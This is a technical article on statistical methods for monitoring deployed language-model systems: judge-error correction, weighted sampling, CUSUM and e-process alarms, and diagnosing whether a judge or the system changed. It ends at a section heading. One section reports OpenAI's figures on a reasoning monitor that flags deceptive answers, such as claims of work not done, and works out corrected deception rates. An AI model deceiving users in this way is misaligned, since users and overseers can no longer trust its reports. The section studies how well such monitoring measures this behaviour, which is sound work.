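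*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that for yes-or-no labels, no standard estimator can beat PPI++ with the best λ. In the paper's simulations, people labelled between 1% and 10% of 2,000 items. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of original prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

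They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human votes available for 10% of the contests. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide, close to the whole scale, with Rogan–Gladen. But the judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity that summed to between 1.14 and 1.46. The textbook formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

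Better judges can make even Rogan–Gladen worthwhile. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the number of scored items is unlimited, Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range widens to 6% to 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

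### Old labels or new ones

Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen, and Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the traffic whose rate they want to estimate. Lee and colleagues also consider a team that labels one calibration set and reuses it on later traffic, where the true rate may differ.

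Suppose the shop measured the judge's average error as 10 points when the true rate was 50%, and the rate then falls to 20%. The judge now flags 42%. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 32%, which is 12 points too high, because the judge's average error is 0.3 − 0.4θ and has grown to 22 points. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 20%, the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a mismatch between the two true rates likewise biased prediction-powered inference but not Rogan–Gladen.

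A better choice of λ doesn't solve the problem for PPI++. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is unbiased with old labels only when λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen formula.

A team that can label 200 random conversations every week should therefore use PPI++. At two minutes each, the labeling would take about seven hours a week. A team that labels a large set twice a year has to use Rogan–Gladen between labeling rounds and accept wider confidence intervals.

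### When error rates don't carry over

The Rogan–Gladen estimator still works when the true rate changes, but only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in current traffic as in the labelled sample. A change in the scorer breaks this assumption, and a change in the text it reads can break it too.

One cause is a change in the mix of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 system card* attributes one score for hateful content to requests to translate text containing disallowed material, which don't violate the company's policies. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 50% of harmless translations but only 1% of other harmless conversations. If translations grow from 1% to 4% of harmless traffic, the false positive rate doubles from 1.5% to 3.0%, and the dashboard shows a rise in violations even though actual violations haven't increased. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for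 each group, correcting within the groups and combining the results. This works for groups the operator has thought of, but each one needs its own labels.

Replacing the monitored model can do more damage. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's:

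| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points |

The shared correction made the error much larger, and its 95% interval (−49 to −19 points) lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval (6 to 24 points) still excluded the true value. The judge did better on maths, and its J didn't differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still turned a true difference of 0.3 points into −8.9. An operator who replaces the assistant's model and keeps the old error rates makes the same kind of comparison, so they should label some of the new model's answers before believing a jump in the corrected rate.

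The labelled items also have to be representative of ordinary traffic. If staff build the calibration set from the hardest cases, the judge will make more mistakes on it, and the correction will subtract too much or divide by too small a number. All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, which is questionable when people disagree about what the rubric means.

### How often GPT-5 deceives its users

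Published rates for real traffic often omit information a reader would need to correct them for the scorer's mistakes. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* reported on a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for deception, such as a claim to have done something the model didn't do. On conversations representative of production traffic, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of answers from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%.

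It is tempting to multiply the flagged share by the precision, which removes the false flags, and divide by the recall, which adds the missed cases. For gpt-5-thinking, this gives 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%. The calculation would be right if the precision were 81% in production, but precision depends on the base rate:

precision = Se × θ / [Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)].

When deception becomes rarer, correct flags become rarer too, while false flags stay about as common, so precision falls.

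Rogan–Gladen needs the specificity, which the card's section on the monitor doesn't give. It could be worked out from the precision and recall if the section gave the share of deceptive conversations in the internal dataset, but that is missing too. The best a reader can do is try several values:

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
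|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 19.7% | Impossible | Impossible |

If half the dataset were deceptive, the monitor would be flagging nearly 20% of honest answers, yet it flagged only 2.1% of all answers in production. Either much less of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary ones. The second explanation is quite plausible, since developers often fill test sets with difficult cases. If it is right, none of the rows would apply.

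In the 5% row, the monitor's precision is 79% for o3 but 51% for gpt-5-thinking, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Applying the published 81% to both models would understate the improvement.

That improvement is much less uncertain than the rates themselves. The drop is 3.2 or 3.3 points in each of the first three rows, because the false positive rate almost cancels out of the difference. This depends on the monitor being equally accurate on both models, and Fiedler's results are a reason to check that. He recommends always reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals.

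OpenAI has since published forecasts of misbehaviour rates, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They had a new model answer prompts from an earlier model's real conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those measured after release. They describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. The same graders were used for the forecasts and the later measurements, so a constant grading error would appear in both. A close match is therefore evidence that the forecasting works, but not that the absolute rates are right.

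Their rates are often tens of cases per 100,000 turns or fewer, and some dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in the sample. For those, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the skew.

### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year. It scores content on the platform rather than the output of a language model, but the statistics are the same.

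The company wants to know what share of views goes to content that violates a policy:

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j,

where C_j is the number of views that item j received that day, and Y_j is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 otherwise. An item with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as an item with one.

Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless items. Pinterest instead gives each item a sampling weight of

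w_j = C_j × (s_j + ε),

where s_j is a risk score from an existing safety model and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. An item's chance of being drawn, p_j, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. After labelling, the system undoes the skew by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection:

θ̂ = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j).

The risk score affects only which items get labelled. It never counts as a label.

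The shop could use its own scorer in the same way. On the earlier example's day, the scorer flagged 650 conversations, of which 160 had wrong answers, and left 9,350 unflagged, of which 40 had wrong answers. Suppose staff read a random half of the flagged conversations and a random tenth of the others, 1,260 in all. They can expect to find 80 wrong answers in the first group and 4 in the second. Each flagged conversation they read stands for 2 and each unflagged one for 10, so the estimate is 80 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 200 wrong answers, or 2%. The margin of error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a uniform sample of the same size and 1.8 for Rogan–Gladen. The shop doesn't need to know the scorer's sensitivity or specificity, because people label every conversation used in the estimate.

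Skewing the sample too far toward high-risk items widens the interval, because a few low-risk items with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues tested this on an artificial population by raising the risk score to different powers, drawing 10,000 items each time. Using the unmodified score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Squaring it narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations.

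An outdated risk score does less harm. When the researchers made the score worse at separating violations from harmless items, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%.

Pinterest labels the sampled items with a multimodal language model, which reads both images and text and follows instructions that policy experts have reviewed. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

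The paper keeps the actual violation rates confidential, but gives relative results for three policy areas:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Violations found per label, compared with sampling by views alone | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times as many | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times as many | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times as many | 5.0% |

The detectable changes are relative, so 6% means a rise from 1% to 1.06%. They are for comparing two separate weeks, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate them as about 0.76 times the daily margin of error divided by the rate, assuming errors on different days are independent. They call this a best case, because day-to-day movements often come from changes in topics or labelling decisions, and more labels don't reduce those movements.

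Pinterest can also use the same daily sample to estimate rates by country, content age or part of the app. It only has to store how many of each sampled item's views came from each segment. The intervals for small segments will be wider.

### Rare events and the decision to correct

Weighted sampling removes the skew in which items the model labels, but not the model's labelling errors. Those matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million views go to violating content, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

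| | Views | Views counted as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violating content | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless content | 999,000 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,899 |

Even with a specificity of 99.9%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate, and about half of all flags are wrong. Missed violations matter much less here, since catching all 1,000 would raise the measured rate only to 0.20%. Pinterest therefore adjusts its labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

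Some rates for language models are even lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking system card* estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs won't violate the harassment policy, which leaves a violation rate of 0.0466%. If the grader used for such an estimate wrongly flagged 0.02% of harmless outputs, false flags would account for over 40% of the measured violation rate.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the example above, the measured rate is 0.19%, so the threshold is a false positive rate of about 0.019%. The actual false positive rate is 0.1%, which is far higher. The shop's measured rate of 6.5% also clearly needs correcting, because its scorer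 has a 5% false positive rate.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply to very rare violations. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.019%, reviewers would have to check nearly 16,000 harmless items and find that the model labelled all of them correctly. The correction is also imprecise. With 10,000 human-checked harmless items, the false positive rate of 0.1% has a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, so the corrected rate would be 0.1%, give or take at least 0.07 percentage points.

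The errors that reviewers find also have to be weighted the same way as the metric. Suppose a tenth of the items attract half of all views, and the model wrongly flags 0.2% of these popular items but only 0.05% of the others. The false positive rate is 0.065% averaged over items but 0.125% averaged over views. If the metric counts views, correcting it with the per-item rate would leave about half of the false positives in the estimate. Pinterest avoids this by using the metric's weighted sampling and reweighting for its human-checked items too.

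False positives inflate the estimated rates of rare violations, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. The model labels the same items again, and policy experts review the violations that contribute most to the rise. If they confirm a labelling problem, the team updates the error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. The experts find that most wrongly flagged items are borderline and few are completely harmless, so a rise caused by false positives may still mean that users are seeing worse content, even if it doesn't break the written policy.

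## Deciding when a series has changed

Even a perfectly corrected failure rate varies by chance. Suppose the shop's staff read 100 randomly chosen conversations a day and mark as failures those in which the assistant didn't solve the customer's problem. Normally 20% fail, but one Tuesday 27% do. The assistant may have got worse, or the sample may have included a larger number of difficult conversations than usual. With samples of 100, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so it will be 27% or more about one day in 18 even if nothing has changed.

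### False alarms and delay

A daily test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 5% of the days when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14 = 51% over two weeks, 79% over 30 days and 99% over 90 days. On average, the first false alarm comes after 1/0.05 = 20 days.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines the average run length as the mean number of observations before an alarm when there is no change. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate. Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A stricter threshold increases both the average run length and the detection delay, so an operator has to decide how much delay to accept for fewer false alarms.

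Retesting all the accumulated data each day doesn't solve the problem. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the chance of a false alarm is 14% after five such tests at the 5% level and 19% after ten. The chance approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for factories in the 1920s. The operator estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from a baseline period and raises an alarm when a new point falls outside μ ± kσ. With the usual k of 3, the shop's limits are 8% and 32%. If the daily rates follow a bell curve, 0.27% of normal days fall outside the limits, so a false alarm occurs every 370 days on average (the average run length). The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is then 63%.

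The chart judges each day separately, which makes it slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum), from 1954, adds up the deviations instead:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5),

where z_t is the day's distance above the baseline in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum back towards 0 in normal times. The maximum keeps it from going below 0, so a run of good days can't offset a new problem. The alarm goes off when C_t exceeds 5, and a second sum watches for falls. If the failure rate were exactly 24% every day, the sum would grow by 0.5 a day and pass 5 on the eleventh day, although no single day came near 32%.

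| True failure rate | Average days to an alarm, control chart | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 22% | 155 | 38 |
| 24% | 44 | 10 |
| 28% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 32% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These are textbook figures for independent, normally distributed readings with a constant spread. CUSUM detects small changes much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. Shin and colleagues note that if the operator knows the distribution of scores before and after the change, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Operators seldom know the distribution after the change.

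### Nights, outages and moving baselines

Both methods assume a stable baseline and independent observations. Suppose the shop wants faster alarms, so it has a judge model mark all 10,000 daily conversations and plots a point for every 100. 18% of conversations fail during the day and 28% fail at night, when no staff can take over. A fifth of conversations arrive at night, so the overall rate is still 20%. With limits of 8% and 32%, the control chart raises about three false alarms every night. The CUSUM grows by 1.5 with each night point, so it raises an alarm after about four points. Comparing each hour with its own baseline solves this, although the shop needs enough past data for each hour, and probably separate baselines for weekends.

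Dependence between conversations also causes false alarms. If 100 consecutive conversations consist of 20 groups of five near-identical ones, as might happen during a payment outage, the standard deviation of each point is 8.9 percentage points instead of 4. About 18% of points would then fall outside the limits even if nothing had changed.

A rolling mean adds dependence to a series because neighbouring points share most of their data. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) shows that when overlapping windows contain g observations each, a standard bound on the noise in their sum has to allow for up to g times the variance. An operator who updates a seven-day rolling mean every day and feeds it into a CUSUM therefore needs much wider limits than those in the table above.

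One practical remedy is the block bootstrap. The shop cuts its baseline into blocks, such as whole days, and joins randomly chosen blocks into many artificial series. It then runs its chart on these series and widens the limits until false alarms are as rare as it wants. The artificial series keep the cycles and clusters that fit inside a block. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026), a paper on finding the points where a document switches between human and AI authorship, uses the bootstrap only as a practical aid and bases its proofs on a different threshold.

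The baseline can also drift for legitimate reasons. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so agents that worked properly had to change too. The researchers condensed the agents' answers into one number per step. A chart with fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms as the agents kept learning, while a chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps rarely raised any.

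Helm and colleagues prove that once a moving baseline's window contains only data from after a lasting change, the chance of an alarm returns to the false alarm rate. The same happens to a CUSUM that uses a moving baseline. If the shop used the last 28 days and its failure rate jumped to 30%, the baseline would be about 30% four weeks later. A slow change might never trigger an alarm. If the rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a day for 100 days, each day would be only about 1.5 points above its baseline, well within normal variation. The proof assumes independent readings, which the researchers say their own simulation doesn't produce, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption. The shop should keep the original baseline and compare against it every month or so, even if it uses a moving one for daily alarms.

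### An alarm as a winning bet

An e-process turns monitoring into a betting game. A program starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 20%. If the claim is true, the game is fair, so a large profit is evidence against the claim.

Let X_t be 1 if conversation t fails and 0 if it passes, and let m be the baseline rate. After each conversation, the wealth becomes

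W_t = W_{t−1} × [1 + λ(X_t − m)],

where λ sets the size of the bet. With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.625, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each pass multiplies it by 0.875. After a failure, two passes and another failure, the wealth is 1.5 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 1.5 = 1.72. At a failure rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the program can't expect to gain.

These multipliers suit a suspected rise in the failure rate from 20% to 30%. A failure is 1.5 times as likely at 30% as at 20% (0.30/0.20), and a pass is 0.875 times as likely (0.70/0.80).

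The same formula works for any score between 0 and 1. With a baseline of 0.2, a score can fall at most 0.2 below it, so the smallest possible multiplier is 1 − 0.2λ, which stays positive for any λ below 5. The bounds therefore limit the loss on each item and keep the wealth from going negative. Without them, a single item could make the wealth negative. For example, a bet that the average delay has fallen below 3 seconds might use the multiplier 1 + 0.1 × (3 − delay), which is −1.7 for a 30-second answer. A bet on longer delays needs only the lower limit of zero. Some e-processes handle unbounded scores, but they need other assumptions, for instance about how common extreme values are.

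Debt would make the evidence worthless. A gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss on a fair coin and is certain to come out ahead eventually. Without credit, reaching 20 times the starting money in a fair game is rare. Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, says how rare. If W_t starts at 1, never goes negative and isn't expected to grow while nothing has changed, then

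P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

For α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. If the series hasn't changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the shop checks it. This is because a player who reached 20 more than 5% of the time, and stopped there, would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

Now suppose the failure rate rises to 30% just as the bet begins. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

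0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 = 0.0282

per conversation. Reaching 20 takes ln 20 = 3.00, so the alarm comes after roughly 3.00/0.0282 = 106 conversations. The shop handles that many in about 15 minutes. The wait varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 90 conversations.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, show that such bets require only that the expected score, given everything so far, stays at m. This is weaker than requiring independent scores, but night-time traffic still violates it. So does an outage, because after several failures about the same payment problem, another is more likely than usual. An hourly value of m fixes the first problem. The outage is harder to handle, but it may be a change the shop wants to know about anyway.

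### Restarting the bet

A bet that starts long before the change loses almost all its wealth before the change happens. At a failure rate of 20%, the wealth typically shrinks by 2.5% with each conversation, leaving about 7 trillionths of a unit after 1,000 conversations. If the failure rate then rises to 30%, the alarm takes about 1,020 more conversations, compared with 106 for a bet that starts at the change.

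Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet with 1 unit at every observation. If L_t is the latest multiplier, the total wealth of all these bets follows the rule

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1),

with M_0 = 0. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM keeps only the most successful bet, which gives M_t = L_t × max(M_{t−1}, 1).

The fresh money weakens the guarantee. An alarm level of 20 now ensures only that the average run length is at least 20 conversations, and the shop handles 20 in three minutes. To limit false alarms to an average of one a year, it could set the level at 3.65 million, the number of conversations in a year. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, this would increase the delay only from 106 conversations to about 540, which the shop handles in under an hour and a half.

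To keep the 5% limit on ever having a false alarm, the shop can give later bets less starting money, so that the starting amounts total at most 1 unit. Later changes then take longer to detect. If the bet that starts at conversation t gets 1/[t(t + 1)] units, a change after a million conversations takes about 980 more conversations to detect.

### Narrow and broad scores

The bet also has to suit the change. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.875, the program typically loses money unless the failure rate is above 24.8%, so a rise to 22% usually goes undetected. Smaller bets can detect it, but they take longer to detect a large rise. The shop can also divide its money between two bets:

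| Bet | Conversations to reach 20 after a rise to 30% | After a rise to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at 30% | 106 | Usually never |
| Aimed at 22% | 276 | 2,460 |
| Half the money on each | 131 | 3,020 |

Dividing the money costs little, because the successful bet only has to reach 40 instead of 20.

The choice of score has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant starts leaving out the sale exception, which raises the overall failure rate from 20% to 22%. A bet on that rate needs about 2,460 conversations to detect the change. A narrow score that counts only this omission might rise from 2% to 4%, and a bet aimed at that change needs only about 380. The number of extra failures is the same, but they are easier to detect when the score excludes other kinds of failure.

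To cover other problems, the shop could run 50 narrow scores and divide its money equally among them. The successful bet would have to reach 1,000, which takes about 870 conversations, still far fewer than the broad score needs. This works only if one of the 50 scores covers the new problem, and someone has to write and check every rubric.

The quality of the score can matter more than the alarm rule. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of stopping a single unsafe or wrong answer while the model is still writing it. A simple threshold, set using labelled examples, was competitive with two monitors based on e-processes and raised correct alarms earlier. For one model's solutions to maths problems, with a tolerance of about 30% false alarms, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when they used a separate verifier model,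 but only about half when they used the writing model's own token probabilities.

### Monitors that learn what to watch

Zhou and colleagues try to combine the speed of a narrow score with the coverage of a broad one. Their program uses past items to estimate when a change might have happened, then trains a classifier to tell items before that point from items after it. The classifier then scores the next item. If the score is higher than the average for a set of calibration items, which are known to predate any change, the program wins money. For example, if the new item scores 0.8 and the calibration items average 0.5, the program's money is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.15. The program then retrains the classifier and repeats the process, starting a new bet at every item as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

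The program can revise its guess any number of times, as long as it settles on a classifier before it sees the next item and never trains the classifier on the calibration set. Otherwise it could win money by fitting chance patterns.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to describe each item to the classifier. One used embeddings. For another, they had GPT-4.1 mini list key phrases, grouped the phrases into topics, and found the topics whose frequency had changed most. The model then proposed yes/no questions about those topics, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and answered them for each item. A combined monitor averaged the wealth from embeddings and from these questions.

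They tested the monitors on three datasets:

| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then combined |
| Photos of seabirds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Combined, then questions |
| Photos of seabirds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Combined, then questions |
| Doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes | The supplier updates its model | Combined and embeddings |

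The notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts the record of each visit and the doctor corrects it. On all three datasets, the best learning monitors had shorter average delays than monitors that watched a fixed direction. On the reviews, the monitor that used the questions was only slightly slower than one that had the true direction of the change from the start. A fixed monitor whose direction came from a written description of the change was surprisingly slow, perhaps because the description poorly predicted where the embeddings would move. In the delay figures, a missed change counts as an alarm at the end of the series, which understates the delay of monitors that often missed the change.

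These results show that learning can speed up detection, but they are weaker evidence about live traffic. The theory assumes independent items, and the experiments drew items at random from pools of "before" and "after" data, which removed any daily cycles or runs of related cases. Traffic with either pattern could trigger many more false alarms than occurred in the experiments.

The false-alarm guarantee is also approximate, since it holds exactly only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set. The experiments used 30 items. A feature present in half of all conversations could easily appear in 40% or 60% of those items, which would make bets on it unfair. In simulations without a change, the average run length still exceeded its target in nearly every setting. The exception was a calibration set of 10 items with the longest target, 10,000 items. The shop handles 10,000 conversations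 a day, so even that target would allow one false alarm a day on average. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for comparisons with a reference distribution, because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Cost is another limit. Monitoring a series of 250 clinical notes with the language model's questions typically cost $13.59, or about 5 cents a note. At that rate, the shop would pay over $500 a day to monitor every conversation, so it would have to monitor only a sample.

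### Changed for better or worse

The change in the clinical notes was real, but it seems to have been mostly an improvement. Many rheumatologists said the update had improved the structure of the drafts and removed unnecessary information. Consistent with this, the language model's questions about unneeded content, such as whether the doctor had deleted redundant sections, applied to an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. The average for questions about corrections to clinical content rose from 56% to 61%. That could mean that the new drafts contained slightly more medical errors, or that doctors noticed more of them once the unneeded content was gone. The alarm can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to read the notes.

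A large volume of data also makes trivial changes detectable. If the shop scores all 10,000 conversations and plots one value a day, the standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, assuming the conversations are independent. The control chart then raises an alarm at 21.2%, a change that few customers would notice.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a warning should detect harmful changes and ignore benign ones. One way is to test whether a failure rate has exceeded an acceptable limit, instead of whether it has changed. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting for this purpose. If the shop can tolerate a failure rate of 25%, it sets m to 0.25 and bets on a rise to 30%, with multipliers of 1.2 for a failure and 0.933 for a pass. At 23%, the program loses money on average, so a harmless rise seldom triggers an alarm. However, the delay is longer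 when the rate does reach 30%. A bet that starts at the change now needs about 470 conversations to reach 20, compared with 106 before.

Such a test works only if the score measures harm, and embedding distance doesn't. An alarm based on embedding distance is better used to choose which conversations staff should read. According to Xie, an operator may also have to discard old calibration guarantees after an alarm and rebuild them for the new conditions.

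## Telling a changed scorer from a changed system

Suppose the shop's weekly quality score has fallen from 0.82 to 0.76, far more than chance would produce. There are four possible causes:

- The system got worse. For example, an update made the assistant leave out the exception for sale items.
- The requests changed. Answers about returns average 0.70 and answers about delivery 0.90. In December, returns made up 40% of the traffic, for a mean of 0.82. In January they make up 70%, for a mean of 0.76, although the assistant answers as well as before.
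- The judge model rates the same text differently, because its provider updated it or someone edited its prompt.
- The judge hasn't changed, but it agrees less with people because the cases are new. The shop has started selling gift subscriptions, and the judge marks down correct answers about cancelling them because they don't match the returns policy in its prompt.

Scores alone can't show whether the scorer or the system changed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the same point about common reliability checks, which use observed scores and so can't separate a judge's behaviour from variation in the items it rates.

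### A test for each cause

To test for a changed judge, the shop gives 200 of December's conversations to the current judge and compares the new scores with the original ones. The texts are identical, so a shift beyond the judge's usual run-to-run noise means the judge has changed. At 0.16 cents a call, this costs 31 cents. The test needs few conversations because it compares two scores for the same conversation. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, 196 conversations give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02. Detecting the same shift between two separate samples, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, takes about 2,450 conversations from each month.

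To test whether a change in the mix of requests lowered the average, the shop averages January's scores within each topic and weights the topics by their December shares. In the example this gives 0.82 again, so the change in topic mix explains the whole fall. The method can't correct for changes within a topic, such as harder questions about returns.

To test whether the system has worsened, the shop puts December's requests to the current assistant and has the current judge rate the old and new answers. Since the requests and the judge are the same for both sets, lower scores for the new answers suggest that the system is the cause. If the returns policy has changed since December, the judge needs to see the policy that applied to each answer. Replaying requests works best for opening questions, because a customer's later messages depend on the assistant's earlier replies. It also misses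 faults that affect only live traffic, like the misrouted requests at Anthropic.

To test the judge on new cases, staff rate 200 random conversations from each month, and the shop compares their ratings with the judge's. Suppose the judge was 0.02 above staff in December and is 0.04 below them in January, but still gives December's conversations the same scores. Then the judge hasn't changed, true quality is still 0.80, and the judge is too harsh on January's cases. The labelling takes about 13 hours. If the gap between judge and staff has a standard deviation of 0.20 across conversations, 200 labels a month are enough to detect this shift of 0.06, but detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 1,570 a month.

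| Cause | Old conversations, rated again | Old requests, answered again | Gap between judge and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse system | Same scores | Lower scores | Usually the same |
| Different requests | Same scores | Same scores | Same |
| Changed judge | Different scores | Same scores | Different |
| Unchanged judge, new cases | Same scores | Same scores | Different |

The causes can also occur together. If the shop replaces the assistant's model, the system changes, and the judge may make different errors on the new model's answers, as Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen.

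### Li's anchor set

Li automates the test for a changed judge. The main monitor tracks the system. A cheap judge rates every item, a strong judge rates a random 30%, and the strong ratings are used to correct the cheap ones, as in prediction-powered inference. For each combination of topic and rubric, an e-process (the running measure of evidence described earlier) tests for a decline.

A second set of e-processes watches the strong judge:

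1. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 items with human labels. The strong judge rates all of them, which establishes its usual gap to people.
2. After every fifth live item, the program draws one of the 200 at random and has the current strong judge rate it again.
3. It computes g = (y − h + 1)/2, where y is the judge's score and h the human label. A g of 0.5 means that they agree.
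4. For each rubric, it bets that the average g has moved, once in each direction. The bet on a harsher judge multiplies its money by 1 + λ(q₀ − g), where q₀ is the usual average.

Suppose the judge normally rates 0.04 above people, so q₀ is 0.52. It now gives 0.50 to an anchor that people rated 0.75, so g is 0.375. With λ = 1, the bet's money grows by a factor of 1.145. With five rubrics there are ten bets, and the alarm sounds when the money in any one of them reaches 100 times its starting amount. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 10%.

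A change in the assistant can't affect the anchors, but a changed judge affects both the anchors and the live scores, so it can set off the main alarm too. A rule therefore compares the two alarms:

- The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, within W items after it, or alone.
- The verdict is "system" if the main alarm sounds and W items pass without an anchor alarm.
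- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm sounds.

A larger W gives the anchors more time to catch up, but the team has to wait longer before it can blame the system.

### What happened in Li's experiments

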